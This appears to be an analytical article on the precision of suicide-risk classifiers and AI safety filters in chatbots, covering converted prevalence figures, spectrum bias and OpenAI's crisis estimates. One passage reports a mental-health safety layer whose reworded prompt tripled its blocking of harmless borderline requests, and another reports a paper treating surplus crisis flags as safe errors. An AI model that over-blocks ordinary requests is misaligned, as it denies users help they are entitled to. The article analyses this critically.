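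High sensitivity for suicidal thoughts in conversations does not imply high sensitivity for suicides either. Teismann and colleagues report that 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not tell others, and that 11% to 17% of people who have attempted suicide say they had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand. A classifier could flag 95% of the conversations in which users express suicidal thoughts and still miss many of the people who later die by suicide, because they never wrote anything it could detect.

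## Suicide-risk classifiers tested on selected examples

Recognising expressions of suicidal thoughts is easier than predicting a death, and language models can score above 95% on it. But researchers usually measure this on test sets with a higher share of suicidal messages than real traffic has. In *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, for instance, three psychologists checked the labels that volunteers had given to chats at an Israeli crisis hotline by reading 200 chats without suicidal content, 200 with general suicide risk and 200 with imminent risk. Studies of live traffic are much scarcer. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* calls research on real-time detection inside consumer chatbots "virtually nonexistent".

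Three recent evaluations illustrate the effect of converting such results to realistic prevalences, here 1% and 0.15%. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports that clinicians found a prevalence of about 1% in a random sample of conversations with the therapy chatbot Ash, and OpenAI estimates 0.15% for weekly ChatGPT users. Before a flag, the odds of a true case are 1 to 99 at 1% prevalence and 1 to 666 at 0.15%. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after a flag.

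### Five prompts, from cautious to extreme

Researchers took 200 segments of real conversations from a deployed mental-health chatbot. Five clinical experts independently labeled every segment for suicide and crisis risk, and their consensus became the reference label. The researchers then gave a language model with no extra training five prompts, each written to make it flag more readily than the last.

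The least sensitive prompt missed 87% of the true cases, a high-sensitivity prompt missed 1.1%, and the most sensitive prompt missed none, but false positives rose as sensitivity increased. Rewording the prompt had much the same effect as lowering a numerical threshold.

The study's abstract does not give the share of true cases, but the high-sensitivity prompt's 1.1% miss rate narrows it down. If that prompt missed one case, there were between 87 and 95 true cases, or 44% to 48% of the segments. If it missed two, about nine in ten segments were true cases. The abstract also gives no false positive rates, so readers cannot calculate precision at any prevalence. If the extreme prompt wrongly flagged 20% of harmless segments, for example, its precision would be 4.8% at a prevalence of 1% and 0.7% at 0.15%.

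At a prevalence of 0.15%, at least half of the extreme prompt's flags would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than one in 666 harmless conversations. The least sensitive prompt finds only 13% of true cases, so its limit would be about one in 5,100. A cautious prompt improves precision only if it cuts false positives by a larger factor than it cuts true positives.

A set of 200 segments is also too small to settle the question. Even if the extreme prompt had wrongly flagged none of the roughly 110 non-cases, its true false positive rate could be as high as 2.7% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Precision would then be 27% at a prevalence of 1% and 5% at 0.15%. The perfect recall is also uncertain, because a model that misses 1% of true cases in the long run would have about a 40% chance of missing none in a test with 90 of them.

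The model erred mostly on segments where the clinicians disagreed with each other, and the researchers conclude that these errors reflect uncertainty that no model could remove. That is plausible for borderline segments, but it doesn't show how the model would classify the many ordinary conversations on which clinicians would rarely disagree. The researchers propose running the sensitive detector separately from the chatbot. A flag would switch the conversation into an emergency mode in which the chatbot keeps supporting the user under stricter safety rules. Low precision matters much less here than it would if a flag led to a call to the user's family.

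Thresholds can also shift unintentionally. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compares three LLM judges (language models prompted to label text) on the same 3,000 items. Claude flagged 16.2% of them as crises, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%, so Claude raised 165 more flags than GPT-5. The paper regards extra flags as errors in the safe direction, since each one only requires a human to take "a second look". This is reasonable for 165 items, but the classifier in the opening example would lead to about 50,000 unnecessary second looks per million conversations.

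*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) gives an example of how much a prompt's wording can affect what a safety layer blocks. The layer, built for mental-health chatbots, applies rules to facts that a prompt extracts. After a team revised both the rules and the extraction prompt, the layer blocked 16% of borderline prompts from a benchmark for over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests), up from 6%. The reworded extraction prompt accounted for 44 of the 50 additional blocks, and the clinicians' changes to the rules accounted for a net 6.

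*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot of a chatbot whose developers deliberately chose a sensitive classifier. In the pilot, 8% of participants triggered at least one alert. Clinicians reviewed all the alerts, and none met the threshold for phoning the participant. The pilot had excluded higher-risk people, such as those with suicidal thinking, so there were probably few urgent cases to find.

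### What an F-score leaves out

Many platforms already use moderation services, programs that score a text for content that may break the rules, including self-harm. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested how well these services measure the severity of suicide risk. They copied 516 posts by hand from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, during one week in May 2026. Kim, a psychiatrist, sorted all the posts into four levels:

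- **Indicator:** a mention of suicide without a clear personal risk, such as worry about a friend
- **Ideation:** passive suicidal thoughts or severe distress, with no plan
- **Behavior:** active suicidal thoughts with signs such as a method or access to means
- **Attempt:** a past or imminent attempt, or immediate danger

Two other psychiatrists also labeled 20 of the posts, and their labels never differed from Kim's by more than one level. Only Kim labeled the other 496 posts.

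The table compares the F-scores of OpenAI's moderation service (the better of two versions by average score) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (the best of the prompted language models). The service's score for Behavior and the model's score for Ideation were calculated from the published averages.

| Level | Share of posts | OpenAI moderation | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 24.6% | 0.42 | 0.79 |
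| Ideation | 10.5% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Behavior | 23.8% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Attempt | 41.1% | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Average of the four | | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The moderation service tended to put posts in the top level, including 69 of the 123 Behavior posts. The language model did better on the other three levels, but part of its advantage may come from the prompt, because Kim wrote both the prompt and the labeling rules. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge this. They also argue against using a yes-or-no flag, because a clinician wants to know what level of response someone needs. This seems right, but each extra level divides the true cases into smaller groups, and the most severe group will usually be the rarest and so need the lowest false positive rate.

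When Krishnan and colleagues merged the top two levels into "high risk" and the bottom two into "low risk", the moderation service had a slightly higher F-score (0.860) than the language model (0.836). These scores are less impressive than they look because 65% of the posts (335 of 516) were high-risk. A program that flagged every post would score 0.787, higher than six of the eleven combinations of model and prompt that the researchers tested without examples or step-by-step reasoning.

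An F-score alone is not enough to calculate how a classifier would perform at another prevalence, because many combinations of sensitivity and false positive rate produce the same score. With 335 high-risk and 181 low-risk posts, a score of 0.860 could mean that the service found 75% of the high-risk posts and flagged no low-risk ones, or that it found every high-risk post and wrongly flagged 60% of the low-risk ones.

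One other published result narrows the range: the service put 21 of the 54 Ideation posts in the top level. It therefore wrongly flagged at least 21 of the 181 low-risk posts, or 11.6%. To reach 0.860 with that many false flags, it must have found at least 80% of the high-risk posts. Its likelihood ratio is therefore at most 80% ÷ 11.6%, or 6.9, and at least 100% ÷ 60%, or 1.7. The converted precision is 1.6% to 6.5% at a prevalence of 1%, and 0.25% to 1.0% at a prevalence of 0.15%.

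These results would be terrible for a deployed system, but they don't show how one would perform, because every low-risk post came from a suicide forum. The conversion therefore applies only to a chatbot whose harmless conversations all resemble posts on that forum. Krishnan and colleagues warn against using the class shares to project deployed precision, and they are collecting a new sample that includes ordinary Reddit posts.

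Krishnan and colleagues also tested the same systems on 405 single sentences written by a clinician, 180 of which made no reference to suicide ("My shoes are tied."). The prompted models scored between 0.84 and 0.93 at separating high from low risk. The moderation service fell to between 0.40 and 0.43, below the 0.50 it would have scored by flagging every sentence. They say that the service rated too many low-risk sentences as high-risk, but a score of 0.43 is possible only if it also missed at least 18% of the high-risk ones. They had set the service's thresholds by eye from its scores on the long Reddit posts, and those thresholds evidently did not suit short sentences.

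### One filter on two balanced test sets

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful of the three evaluations for conversion because it reports all the counts. Most of its authors work for Verily, the health technology company that built the filter. The filter is a language model prompted to detect eight kinds of crisis: suicide, self-harm, psychosis, abuse, neglect, eating disorders, substance misuse and violence towards others.

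The first test set has 1,800 messages that language models wrote, half of them crisis messages. Two clinicians labeled them and agreed almost perfectly. This is not surprising, because about 91% of the crisis messages state the risk directly, as in "I want to kill myself", while the non-crisis messages are about appointments, insurance, test results, diet and similar matters.

The second set has 794 messages written by people, taken from the suicide and self-harm part of Aegis, a public dataset by the chip maker NVIDIA. Half are again crises. Two clinicians reviewed the existing labels and changed 55 of them, or 7%. Nelson and colleagues do not describe the non-crisis messages, but since these come from a collection about suicide and self-harm, they are probably much more similar to real crisis messages than questions about insurance are.

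On the first set, the filter missed 9 of the 900 crisis messages and wrongly flagged 7 of the 900 others. Its likelihood ratio is 891 ÷ 7, or 127. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds that a flagged message is a crisis message are 127 to 99, a precision of 56%. At 0.15%, the odds are 127 to 666, a precision of 16%. The next table gives the same conversion for both sets and for two general moderation tools, OpenAI's service and NVIDIA's NeMo.

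| Classifier | Test set | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision in test | At 1% | At 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | Health messages | 99.0% | 0.8% | 99.2% | 56% | 16% |
| Verily | Aegis | 98.2% | 14.1% | 87.5% | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| OpenAI | Health messages | 41.9% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 79% | 36% |
| OpenAI | Aegis | 88.2% | 10.1% | 89.8% | 8.1% | 1.3% |
| NeMo | Health messages | 75.9% | 24.4% | 75.6% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
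| NeMo | Aegis | 90.7% | 11.3% | 88.9% | 7.5% | 1.2% |

On the health messages, OpenAI's service raised fewer false alarms than the Verily filter but missed more crises. At a prevalence of 0.15%, 36% of OpenAI's flags would be right, more than twice the Verily filter's share, but the service missed 523 of the 900 crises. Many of those were of kinds it was not designed to find, such as neglect. The 36% also depends on a single false positive, and a second would lower it to 22%. The Verily filter's precision is uncertain too, and could be anywhere from 9% to 27% given the confidence interval for its specificity.

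Nelson and colleagues publish their own projections for prevalences from 0.5% to 5%. They sensibly conclude that even the best filters will raise many false alarms when crises are rare, so a human should review the flags. In their abstract, however, they give the sensitivity and specificity but none of the projections, and they call the filter's performance "robust" and "generalizable". The filter found nearly all the crises in both sets, but its false positive rate was 18 times as high in the second as in the first.

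Prevalence can't explain that difference, because crises made up half of each test set. The difference looks modest in the precision measured in the tests, 99.2% compared with 87.5%, but at a prevalence of 0.15% the converted figures are 16% and 1.0%. A reader who had seen only one of the tests could not have known that the other result was possible.

### Harder and easier non-cases

A classifier has a different false positive rate for each kind of harmless text, and the single rate used in the conversion is an average weighted by how common each kind is in the test set. A joke about dying of embarrassment, a murder scene in a novel, a sad song lyric, a student's question about suicide statistics and a mother's message about her son's self-harm all use crisis language, though the writer may be in no danger. These are hard negatives, which are non-cases that are easily mistaken for true cases.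 Small talk and recipe requests are easy negatives.

David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described the equivalent problem for medical tests in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978. Many diagnostic tests had seemed promising at first but proved worthless, they argued, partly because researchers had tried them on too narrow a range of ill and healthy people. A test that separates very ill patients from healthy volunteers may fail when doctors need to tell patients with the disease from patients who have a different disease with similar symptoms. This problem is now called spectrum bias.

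The Verily filter's results on two test sets show how much the choice of test examples could matter. The filter wrongly flagged 0.8% of ordinary harmless messages and 14.1% of harmless messages that touch on suicide or self-harm. Suppose those rates hold and the filter finds 99% of true cases.

| Share of harmless messages that touch on suicide or self-harm | False positive rate | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.15% |
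|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 56% | 16% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 52% | 14% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 41% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 32% | 6.6% |
| All | 14.1% | 6.6% | 1.0% |

If one in 20 harmless messages is of the hard kind, those messages produce about half of all false flags. A developer who tests only on messages about appointments and insurance would therefore expect 16% precision at the lower prevalence but get 9.3%.

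Precision in deployment can also be higher than the converted figure. Users of a general chatbot mostly ask about things even further from a crisis than their health. If the filter wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 such messages, and 1% of harmless messages were as hard to classify as those in Aegis, its overall false positive rate would be 0.15%. At a prevalence of 0.15%, its precision would then be about 50%, three times the figure converted from the health messages and almost fifty times the one from Aegis. The one-in-10,000 rate is hypothetical, but the published results don't rule it out.

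The filter's suicide label shows the same effect within one test set. The filter wrongly applied this label to 17 messages. Only 7 non-crisis messages were flagged at all, so at least 10 of the 17 were about some other crisis. Other crises made up nearly half of the messages that were not about suicide, a far higher share than in real traffic. Applying the test set's error rates at a prevalence of 0.15% gives the suicide label a precision of 12%. If other crises are rare enough to ignore, its precision is at least 15%.

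Messages that are hard for one classifier may be easier for another. NeMo wrongly flagged 24% of the health messages but only 11% of the supposedly harder Aegis ones. Nelson and colleagues note that NVIDIA had trained NeMo on messages from Aegis, which may be the reason.

The selection of true cases can also mislead. A classifier that finds 99% of direct statements may find a far smaller share of hints. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that, in simulations, chatbots often miss indirect language, ambiguous statements and signs of risk spread over several messages, all of which are common among adolescents. Lower sensitivity would reduce precision in proportion and, more seriously, the classifier would miss more people.

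### When young people joke about self-harm

In *Triaging Casual From Critical*, Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026) measured how hard jokes and exaggeration are for a classifier. They used private Instagram conversations that 151 people aged 13 to 21 had donated to research. Annotators found 2,019 stretches of conversation containing the language of self-harm or suicide and sorted them into personal disclosures, talk about other people, and hyperbole, meaning jokes and exaggerations such as "This homework is killing me!"

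The researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to separate self-harm messages from other messages, which it did with 99% accuracy. But a joke about suicide counted as a self-harm message in this task. When the model had to tell the three kinds of message apart, its accuracy fell to 89%. It found 73% of the personal disclosures and was right about 86% of the messages it labeled as disclosures.

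The article's text and one of its tables give opposite figures for how common the jokes were. The reported accuracies fit only the table, in which hyperbole makes up 62.5% of the conversations and personal disclosures 24.7%. At those rates, even a detector that flagged all self-harm language and nothing else would be right only about a quarter of the time if its purpose was to find young people at risk. The share might differ among chatbot users, because the researchers recruited young people who had experienced uncomfortable conversations on Instagram, and people may joke less with a chatbot than with their friends.

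The published precision and recall imply that the model mistook about 4% to 5% of the jokes and conversations about others for personal disclosures. The effect on precision depends on how much of the harmless traffic consists of such jokes and conversations. At a prevalence of 0.15%, half of the flags could be right if the false positive rate were 0.15%. If jokes and conversations about others make up 1% of harmless traffic, these mistakes add only about 0.05 percentage points to the false positive rate. If they make up 10%, the mistakes add about 0.45 points, which alone would make most flags wrong.

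A person reading a single message could make some of the same mistakes. One young person wrote about wanting to die after getting a flirtatious message from someone in a Boy Scout uniform, and the model took it literally. In another conversation, the model classified a reaction to news of someone else's suicide as a personal disclosure. Replies such as laughter or a friend's plea not to do it often made the meaning clear. With a longer stretch of conversation, the model's overall accuracy rose to 91% and it found 79% of the personal disclosures. Its precision for disclosures fell from 86% to 83%, however, so the added context helped it find more young people at risk but did not make its flags more reliable.

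In the researchers' breakdown of 83 errors, the model took 15 jokes for personal disclosures but dismissed 39 personal disclosures as jokes. Young people sometimes describe a real wish to die with the same slang and exaggeration they use in jokes. Training a classifier to ignore jokes will remove some false flags, but the classifier may also learn to ignore people who are serious but use a joking tone.

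## OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis

The 0.15% in the conversions above comes from a post OpenAI published on October 27, 2025. The company estimated how common three kinds of trouble were among ChatGPT users, as a share of weekly active users and of messages.

| | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.05% contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent |
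| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% show possible signs of a related mental health emergency | 0.01% show such signs |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% show such signs |

One person can show more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. OpenAI called the figures its current best estimates and warned that they might change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour changed.

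OpenAI also warned that when something is this rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported number. In a footnote, it explained that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It gave the example of a disease that affects one in 10,000 people, for which "even a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones".

If one in 10,000 people has a condition, even a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag about 101 healthy people for each sick person it correctly flags. OpenAI estimates that the same share of messages, one in 10,000, shows signs of psychosis or mania.

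The post gives no sensitivity, specificity or precision for whatever system produced these estimates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, doesn't give them either, because it evaluates only the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, raises the count of weekly users to more than 900 million but gives no new prevalence estimates or error rates. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, again reports how well the chatbot replies.

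OpenAI probably has the data to calculate one of the missing figures. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that can alert a friend or relative when a user seems to be in danger. Automated monitoring flags a conversation, and a small team of trained people reviews it before OpenAI notifies anyone. The share of flags that these reviewers confirm would be the precision on deployment traffic, at least for people who have turned the feature on, but OpenAI doesn't publish it. OpenAI says that "no system is perfect", and the feature's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, warns that a notification may not reflect exactly what someone is experiencing.

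### How errors distort a prevalence estimate

The simplest way for a company to estimate prevalence is to run a classifier over all its users and report the share it flags. This share, called the flag rate or apparent prevalence, usually differs from the true prevalence. Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie discuss the same problem in blood tests for past infection, where the share of people who test positive typically differs from the share who have had the disease.

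Write $q$ for the flag rate and, as before, $p$ for the prevalence, $s$ for the sensitivity and $f$ for the false positive rate. The flags consist of true cases that the classifier catches and non-cases that it wrongly flags:

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

The right-hand side is the denominator of Bayes' rule. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $q = f + p\,(s-f)$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f} = \frac{\text{flag rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

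This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. The numerator subtracts the flags the classifier would raise even if there were no true cases. Dividing by $s-f$ then scales up the remainder, mainly to make up for the true cases the classifier missed.

The next table applies the correction to a flag rate of 0.15%, assuming a sensitivity of 90%. The last column uses 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had in October 2025.

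| Specificity | True prevalence | Share of flags that are right | True cases among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.17% | 100% | 1.3 million |
| 99.99% | 0.16% | 93% | 1.2 million |
| 99.95% | 0.11% | 67% | 890,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | 33% | 440,000 |
| 99.85% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

These numbers are illustrative. OpenAI does not say how it got the 0.15% from its detection system, or whether it corrected for errors, so the true prevalence could match any of these rows or none of them. The table shows that the estimate depends heavily on specificity. It falls from 890,000 people to zero when specificity drops from 99.95% to 99.85%, a difference that would be lost to rounding in most evaluations.

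Missed cases lower the estimate. If the system never wrongly flagged anyone but found only half of the true cases, the true prevalence would be 0.30%, twice the flag rate. The flag rate equals the prevalence only when false positives and missed cases are equally numerous. The Bristol Vaccine Centre calculates in the documentation for its statistical software that, for a test with 80% sensitivity at a prevalence of 10%, this requires a specificity of 97.8%. With any lower specificity, the flag rate is an overestimate. At a prevalence of 0.15% and a sensitivity of 90%, the specificity would have to be 99.985%.

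A false positive rate above 0.15% would make the corrected prevalence negative, which is impossible. Researchers usually report zero instead, but this isn't evidence that nobody is at risk. The negative result could mean that specificity was measured on conversations that were harder to classify than real ones, or that the sample was too small.

Ruling out a false positive rate above 0.05% with 95% confidence would take a sample of about 6,000 harmless users with no false flags. Habibzadeh and colleagues simulated this situation, where the sensitivity and specificity are themselves uncertain. A company that reports a corrected prevalence should include this uncertainty in its confidence interval, because an interval based only on the number of users screened would be far too narrow with 800 million users.

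A company with human reviewers can avoid measuring such a tiny false positive rate. The reviewers read a random sample of flags and record the share that are right, which is the precision. The true cases caught are then the flag rate times the precision, so

$$p = \frac{q \times \text{precision}}{s}$$

If 67% of the flags are right and the system finds 90% of true cases, the true rate is 0.15% × 0.67 ÷ 0.90, or 0.11%, as in the table. A few hundred flags would be enough to estimate the precision reasonably well. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because reviewers have to find the cases the system missed, which in this example are only about one in 9,000 unflagged users.

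OpenAI may have done something like this, and the footnote is a reason to hope so. In that case, its 0.15% could already be corrected and fairly accurate. A company that wants to catch people in danger will set a low threshold and accept false positives, which is sensible for deciding how to respond. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its more careful reasoning models, where a false alarm does little harm. But if the company counted the flags from a system with such a threshold without correcting them, its prevalence estimate would probably be too high.

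### Messages, conversations and users

A classifier can judge a single message, a whole conversation, or everything a user writes in a week. Prevalence and error rates differ among the three, so a figure for one can't be used for another.

OpenAI's two suicide figures use different definitions as well as different units. The figure of 0.15% of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure of 0.05% of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. A message saying only that life no longer seemed worth living might count toward the 0.05% without its sender counting toward the 0.15%. OpenAI does not report what share of users showed any sign of suicidal thoughts, but it is presumably higher than 0.15%.

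The post gives no figure for conversations either. Suppose users who show signs of suicidal planning have as many conversations as other users, and the signs appear in one in five of their conversations. The prevalence among all conversations would then be 0.03%. At that prevalence, the classifier in the opening example would have a precision of 0.6%, compared with 2.8% at a prevalence of 0.15%.

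Error rates change even more between units. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless messages, one in 10,000, and the company treats a user as flagged if the classifier flags any of their messages. If the errors are independent, a user who sends $n$ harmless messages escapes a false flag only if the classifier is right all $n$ times, so the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^n$$

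A classifier with a specificity of 99.99% for messages would wrongly flag about 1% of users who each send 100 harmless messages, so its specificity for users is only 99%. These false flags alone would be more than six times OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of crisis. Even if the classifier caught every true case, only about 13% of the users it flagged would be true cases. To reach a specificity of 99.95% for users who send 100 messages, it could make no more than one error in 200,000 harmless messages.

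The risk of a false flag also rises with the number of messages a person sends. At the same error rate, someone who sends 10 messages a week has a 0.1% chance of a false flag that week, and someone who sends 1,000 has a 9.5% chance. Over a year, about 41% of people who send 100 messages a week would get at least one. A system that keeps flags permanently would therefore have flags on record for many of its heaviest users, whether or not they had ever been in distress.

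In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the classifier mistakes a novelist's murder scenes for threats, it will probably do so again in the next chapter. The total number of false flags stays the same, but they fall on fewer people. A million users who send 100 harmless messages each would produce 10,000 false flags. Independent errors would spread these over about 9,950 users, or 1%, which is close to the worst case. If each affected user received 10 false flags, only 1,000 users would be affected, or 0.1%. If the classifier misread every message from some users and none from the rest, 100 users would be affected, or 0.01%.

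Clustered errors are harder to correct, however. If errors were independent, a company could require two flagged messages before acting, which would reduce the share of harmless users flagged from 1% to about 0.005%. That rule would hardly help the novelist, who would probably be flagged again the next week.

The same reasoning applies to true cases. If a classifier detects 60% of messages that express suicidal intent and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses all five such messages from one person is only about 1%. But it may miss all five if the person always writes in hints that it can't recognise.

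OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania suggest that flags cluster in the same users, provided that the user and message estimates come from the same flags. The share of users flagged (0.07%) is seven times the share of messages flagged (0.01%), so flagged users average one flagged message for every seven messages the average user sends. If the average user sends 28 messages a week, for example, a flagged user has about four flagged ones. Independent errors would nearly always produce only one per user, so they can't explain most of these flags, although repeated errors about the same people could.

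In its post of May 14, 2026, OpenAI explains that some requests can look harmless until read alongside signs of distress in earlier messages or conversations. It therefore introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can consult for a limited time when there is a serious safety concern. These should help ChatGPT find people whom a message-by-message classifier would miss. They could also make its errors less independent, since a mistaken note may affect how ChatGPT interprets the next conversation. OpenAI gave the notes an average factuality score of 4.34 out of 5, but doesn't say how often ChatGPT writes one about someone who was never at risk.

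### Scores for detection and scores for replies

OpenAI's post also gives much larger percentages, but these measure how often the model's responses complied with the company's desired behaviour, not how accurately the company detects distress. In an automated evaluation of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 complied 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. For conversations about psychosis, mania and other mental health problems, the score rose from 27% to 92%.

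These scores are based on the chatbot's replies, which OpenAI's addendum says a language model checks for anything that company policy disallows. A chatbot can pass by giving a harmless answer to someone whose distress it never noticed, or fail by recognising the distress and responding badly, so the 91% is not a sensitivity. It isn't a specificity or a precision either, because calculating those would require the test to include harmless conversations. Without them, a chatbot that treated every user as suicidal might do very well on the suicide test.

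The 91% doesn't give the failure rate in ordinary use either. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to draw out bad replies, and it warns in both documents that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The 91% therefore shouldn't be combined with the estimate of 1.2 million people, though V2 Radio's *Over 1.2m people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide* mentions the two close together. Applying the 9% failure rate to everyone with signs of suicidal planning would give 108,000 people a week, but most of them probably have conversations that are easier to handle than the test cases. The real number could be far lower, and the post doesn't give enough information to calculate it.

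OpenAI reports one result for replies in real traffic, a reduction of about 65% in responses that fall short of its standards on suicide and self-harm. This is a relative change, so it could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The figure also depends on detection, because OpenAI has to find the relevant conversations before it can grade the replies. If many of those conversations are false positives, the result partly measures how ChatGPT replies to people who were never in crisis.

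Clinicians also graded some replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI gives no agreement rate for the harder question of whether a user's words count as a sign of suicidal planning.

OpenAI's May 2026 post also doesn't report how many people the system wrongly treats as being at risk. OpenAI says safe responses in long simulated conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The closest it comes to measuring false positives is a test of ordinary chats, in which users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the safety summaries, but that is reassuring only about the replies.

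In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, which can alert a linked parent when a child seems to be in danger. Common Sense Media's research group, the Youth AI Safety Institute, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers received no alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. The four alerts they did receive came from accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026). OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a new account, but Fowler reports that they also failed well after that period.

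Those results cover detection, and the replies were scored separately. Among prompts that clinical reviewers thought warranted a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its responses before the launch and 23% after it. In another test, the chatbot acknowledged that a user was 13, but the system that sorts accounts by age kept treating the user as an adult.

The missing alerts are good evidence that the alert system had poor sensitivity to a first disclosure on a new account. They can't be used to correct the 0.15% figure, because the alerts come from a separate system that has its own threshold and that OpenAI introduced for a different purpose. The testers looked only for missed crises, so their results don't measure how often parents receive false alarms.

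### From 0.15% to "over a million people"

OpenAI's post gives percentages but no headcounts, so reporters calculated their own. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, noted that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users and that 0.15% of them is more than a million people. Using the same method, Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* estimated that 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning, 1.2 million show a potentially unhealthy attachment and 560,000 show signs of psychosis or mania.

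The multiplication is correct, and the absolute number is worth knowing because 0.15% sounds negligible even when it represents more than a million people. But several reports dropped the qualifications. OpenAI had estimated how many users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". V2 Radio reported that 1.2 million people have conversations indicating that they are planning to take their own lives. Moore, writing for the British radio station LBC, said OpenAI had revealed that "a staggering" 1.2 million people discuss taking their own lives with ChatGPT. In the headline of *ChatGPT* (2025), The BMJ reported that more than a million users show signs of "mental health distress and mania", although OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania is about half that.

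The estimated number of people has also grown without any new measurement. In August 2026, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied 0.15% by 900 million users to get more than 1.35 million people. It cautioned that this holds only if the number of users is accurate, but the 0.15% is probably the less reliable figure, and it was ten months old by then. By September 2026, ChatGPT's claimed weekly users had passed one billion, and the same rate applied to one billion gives 1.5 million.

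It seems reasonable to take OpenAI's estimate of "over a million" as meaning somewhere between several hundred thousand and a few million people. In the illustrative table, a specificity of 99.9% would put the true number at about 440,000. If the system instead made no false positives but found only half of the true cases, the number would be 2.4 million. A true number of zero is arithmetically possible but not believable. Platformer cites a National Alliance on Mental Illness figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, and some people with such thoughts will certainly mention them to a chatbot they use every week.

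An estimate this rough is more useful for showing that the problem is large than for showing whether it is getting better. Platformer hoped OpenAI would publish updated figures within six months or a year, so that readers could see whether its changes had reduced the harms. A drop from 0.15% to 0.10% could mean that a third fewer users were showing signs of suicidal planning. But if OpenAI reports uncorrected flag rates, the drop could equally mean that an improved classifier had cut its false positive rate by 0.05 percentage points while users stayed the same.

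## An audit of 20,000 conversations with the therapy chatbot Ash

Slingshot AI, a New York company, makes Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. The company's 2026 audit of Ash, in *Beyond Simulations*, is one of very few published measurements of how often a suicide-risk detector is right in real conversations, and it includes the kind of counts that OpenAI's post omits. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot, and it also reports that Ash gave harmful answers to test prompts less often than six general-purpose models, so the company has a commercial interest in the results.

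A true case in this audit is a conversation that contains suicidal thoughts or non-suicidal self-injury, meaning self-harm without an intent to die. Ash should detect the risk and offer crisis resources, such as the American crisis line 988. A separate safety classifier screens the conversation and can trigger extra safeguards.

To look for cases the classifier had missed, the researchers ran an LLM judge on each conversation four times. The judge's answers can vary between runs, so the number of runs that flag a conversation works as a rough score. When enough runs flagged a conversation the classifier had not, two clinicians read it. They agreed on 332 of 343 conversations, and a third clinician decided the other 11. For each confirmed case, the researchers checked whether the chatbot had still offered crisis resources.

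| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled at random | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also flagged by the classifier, so not reviewed | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as true cases | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but no crisis resources offered | 3 | 0 |

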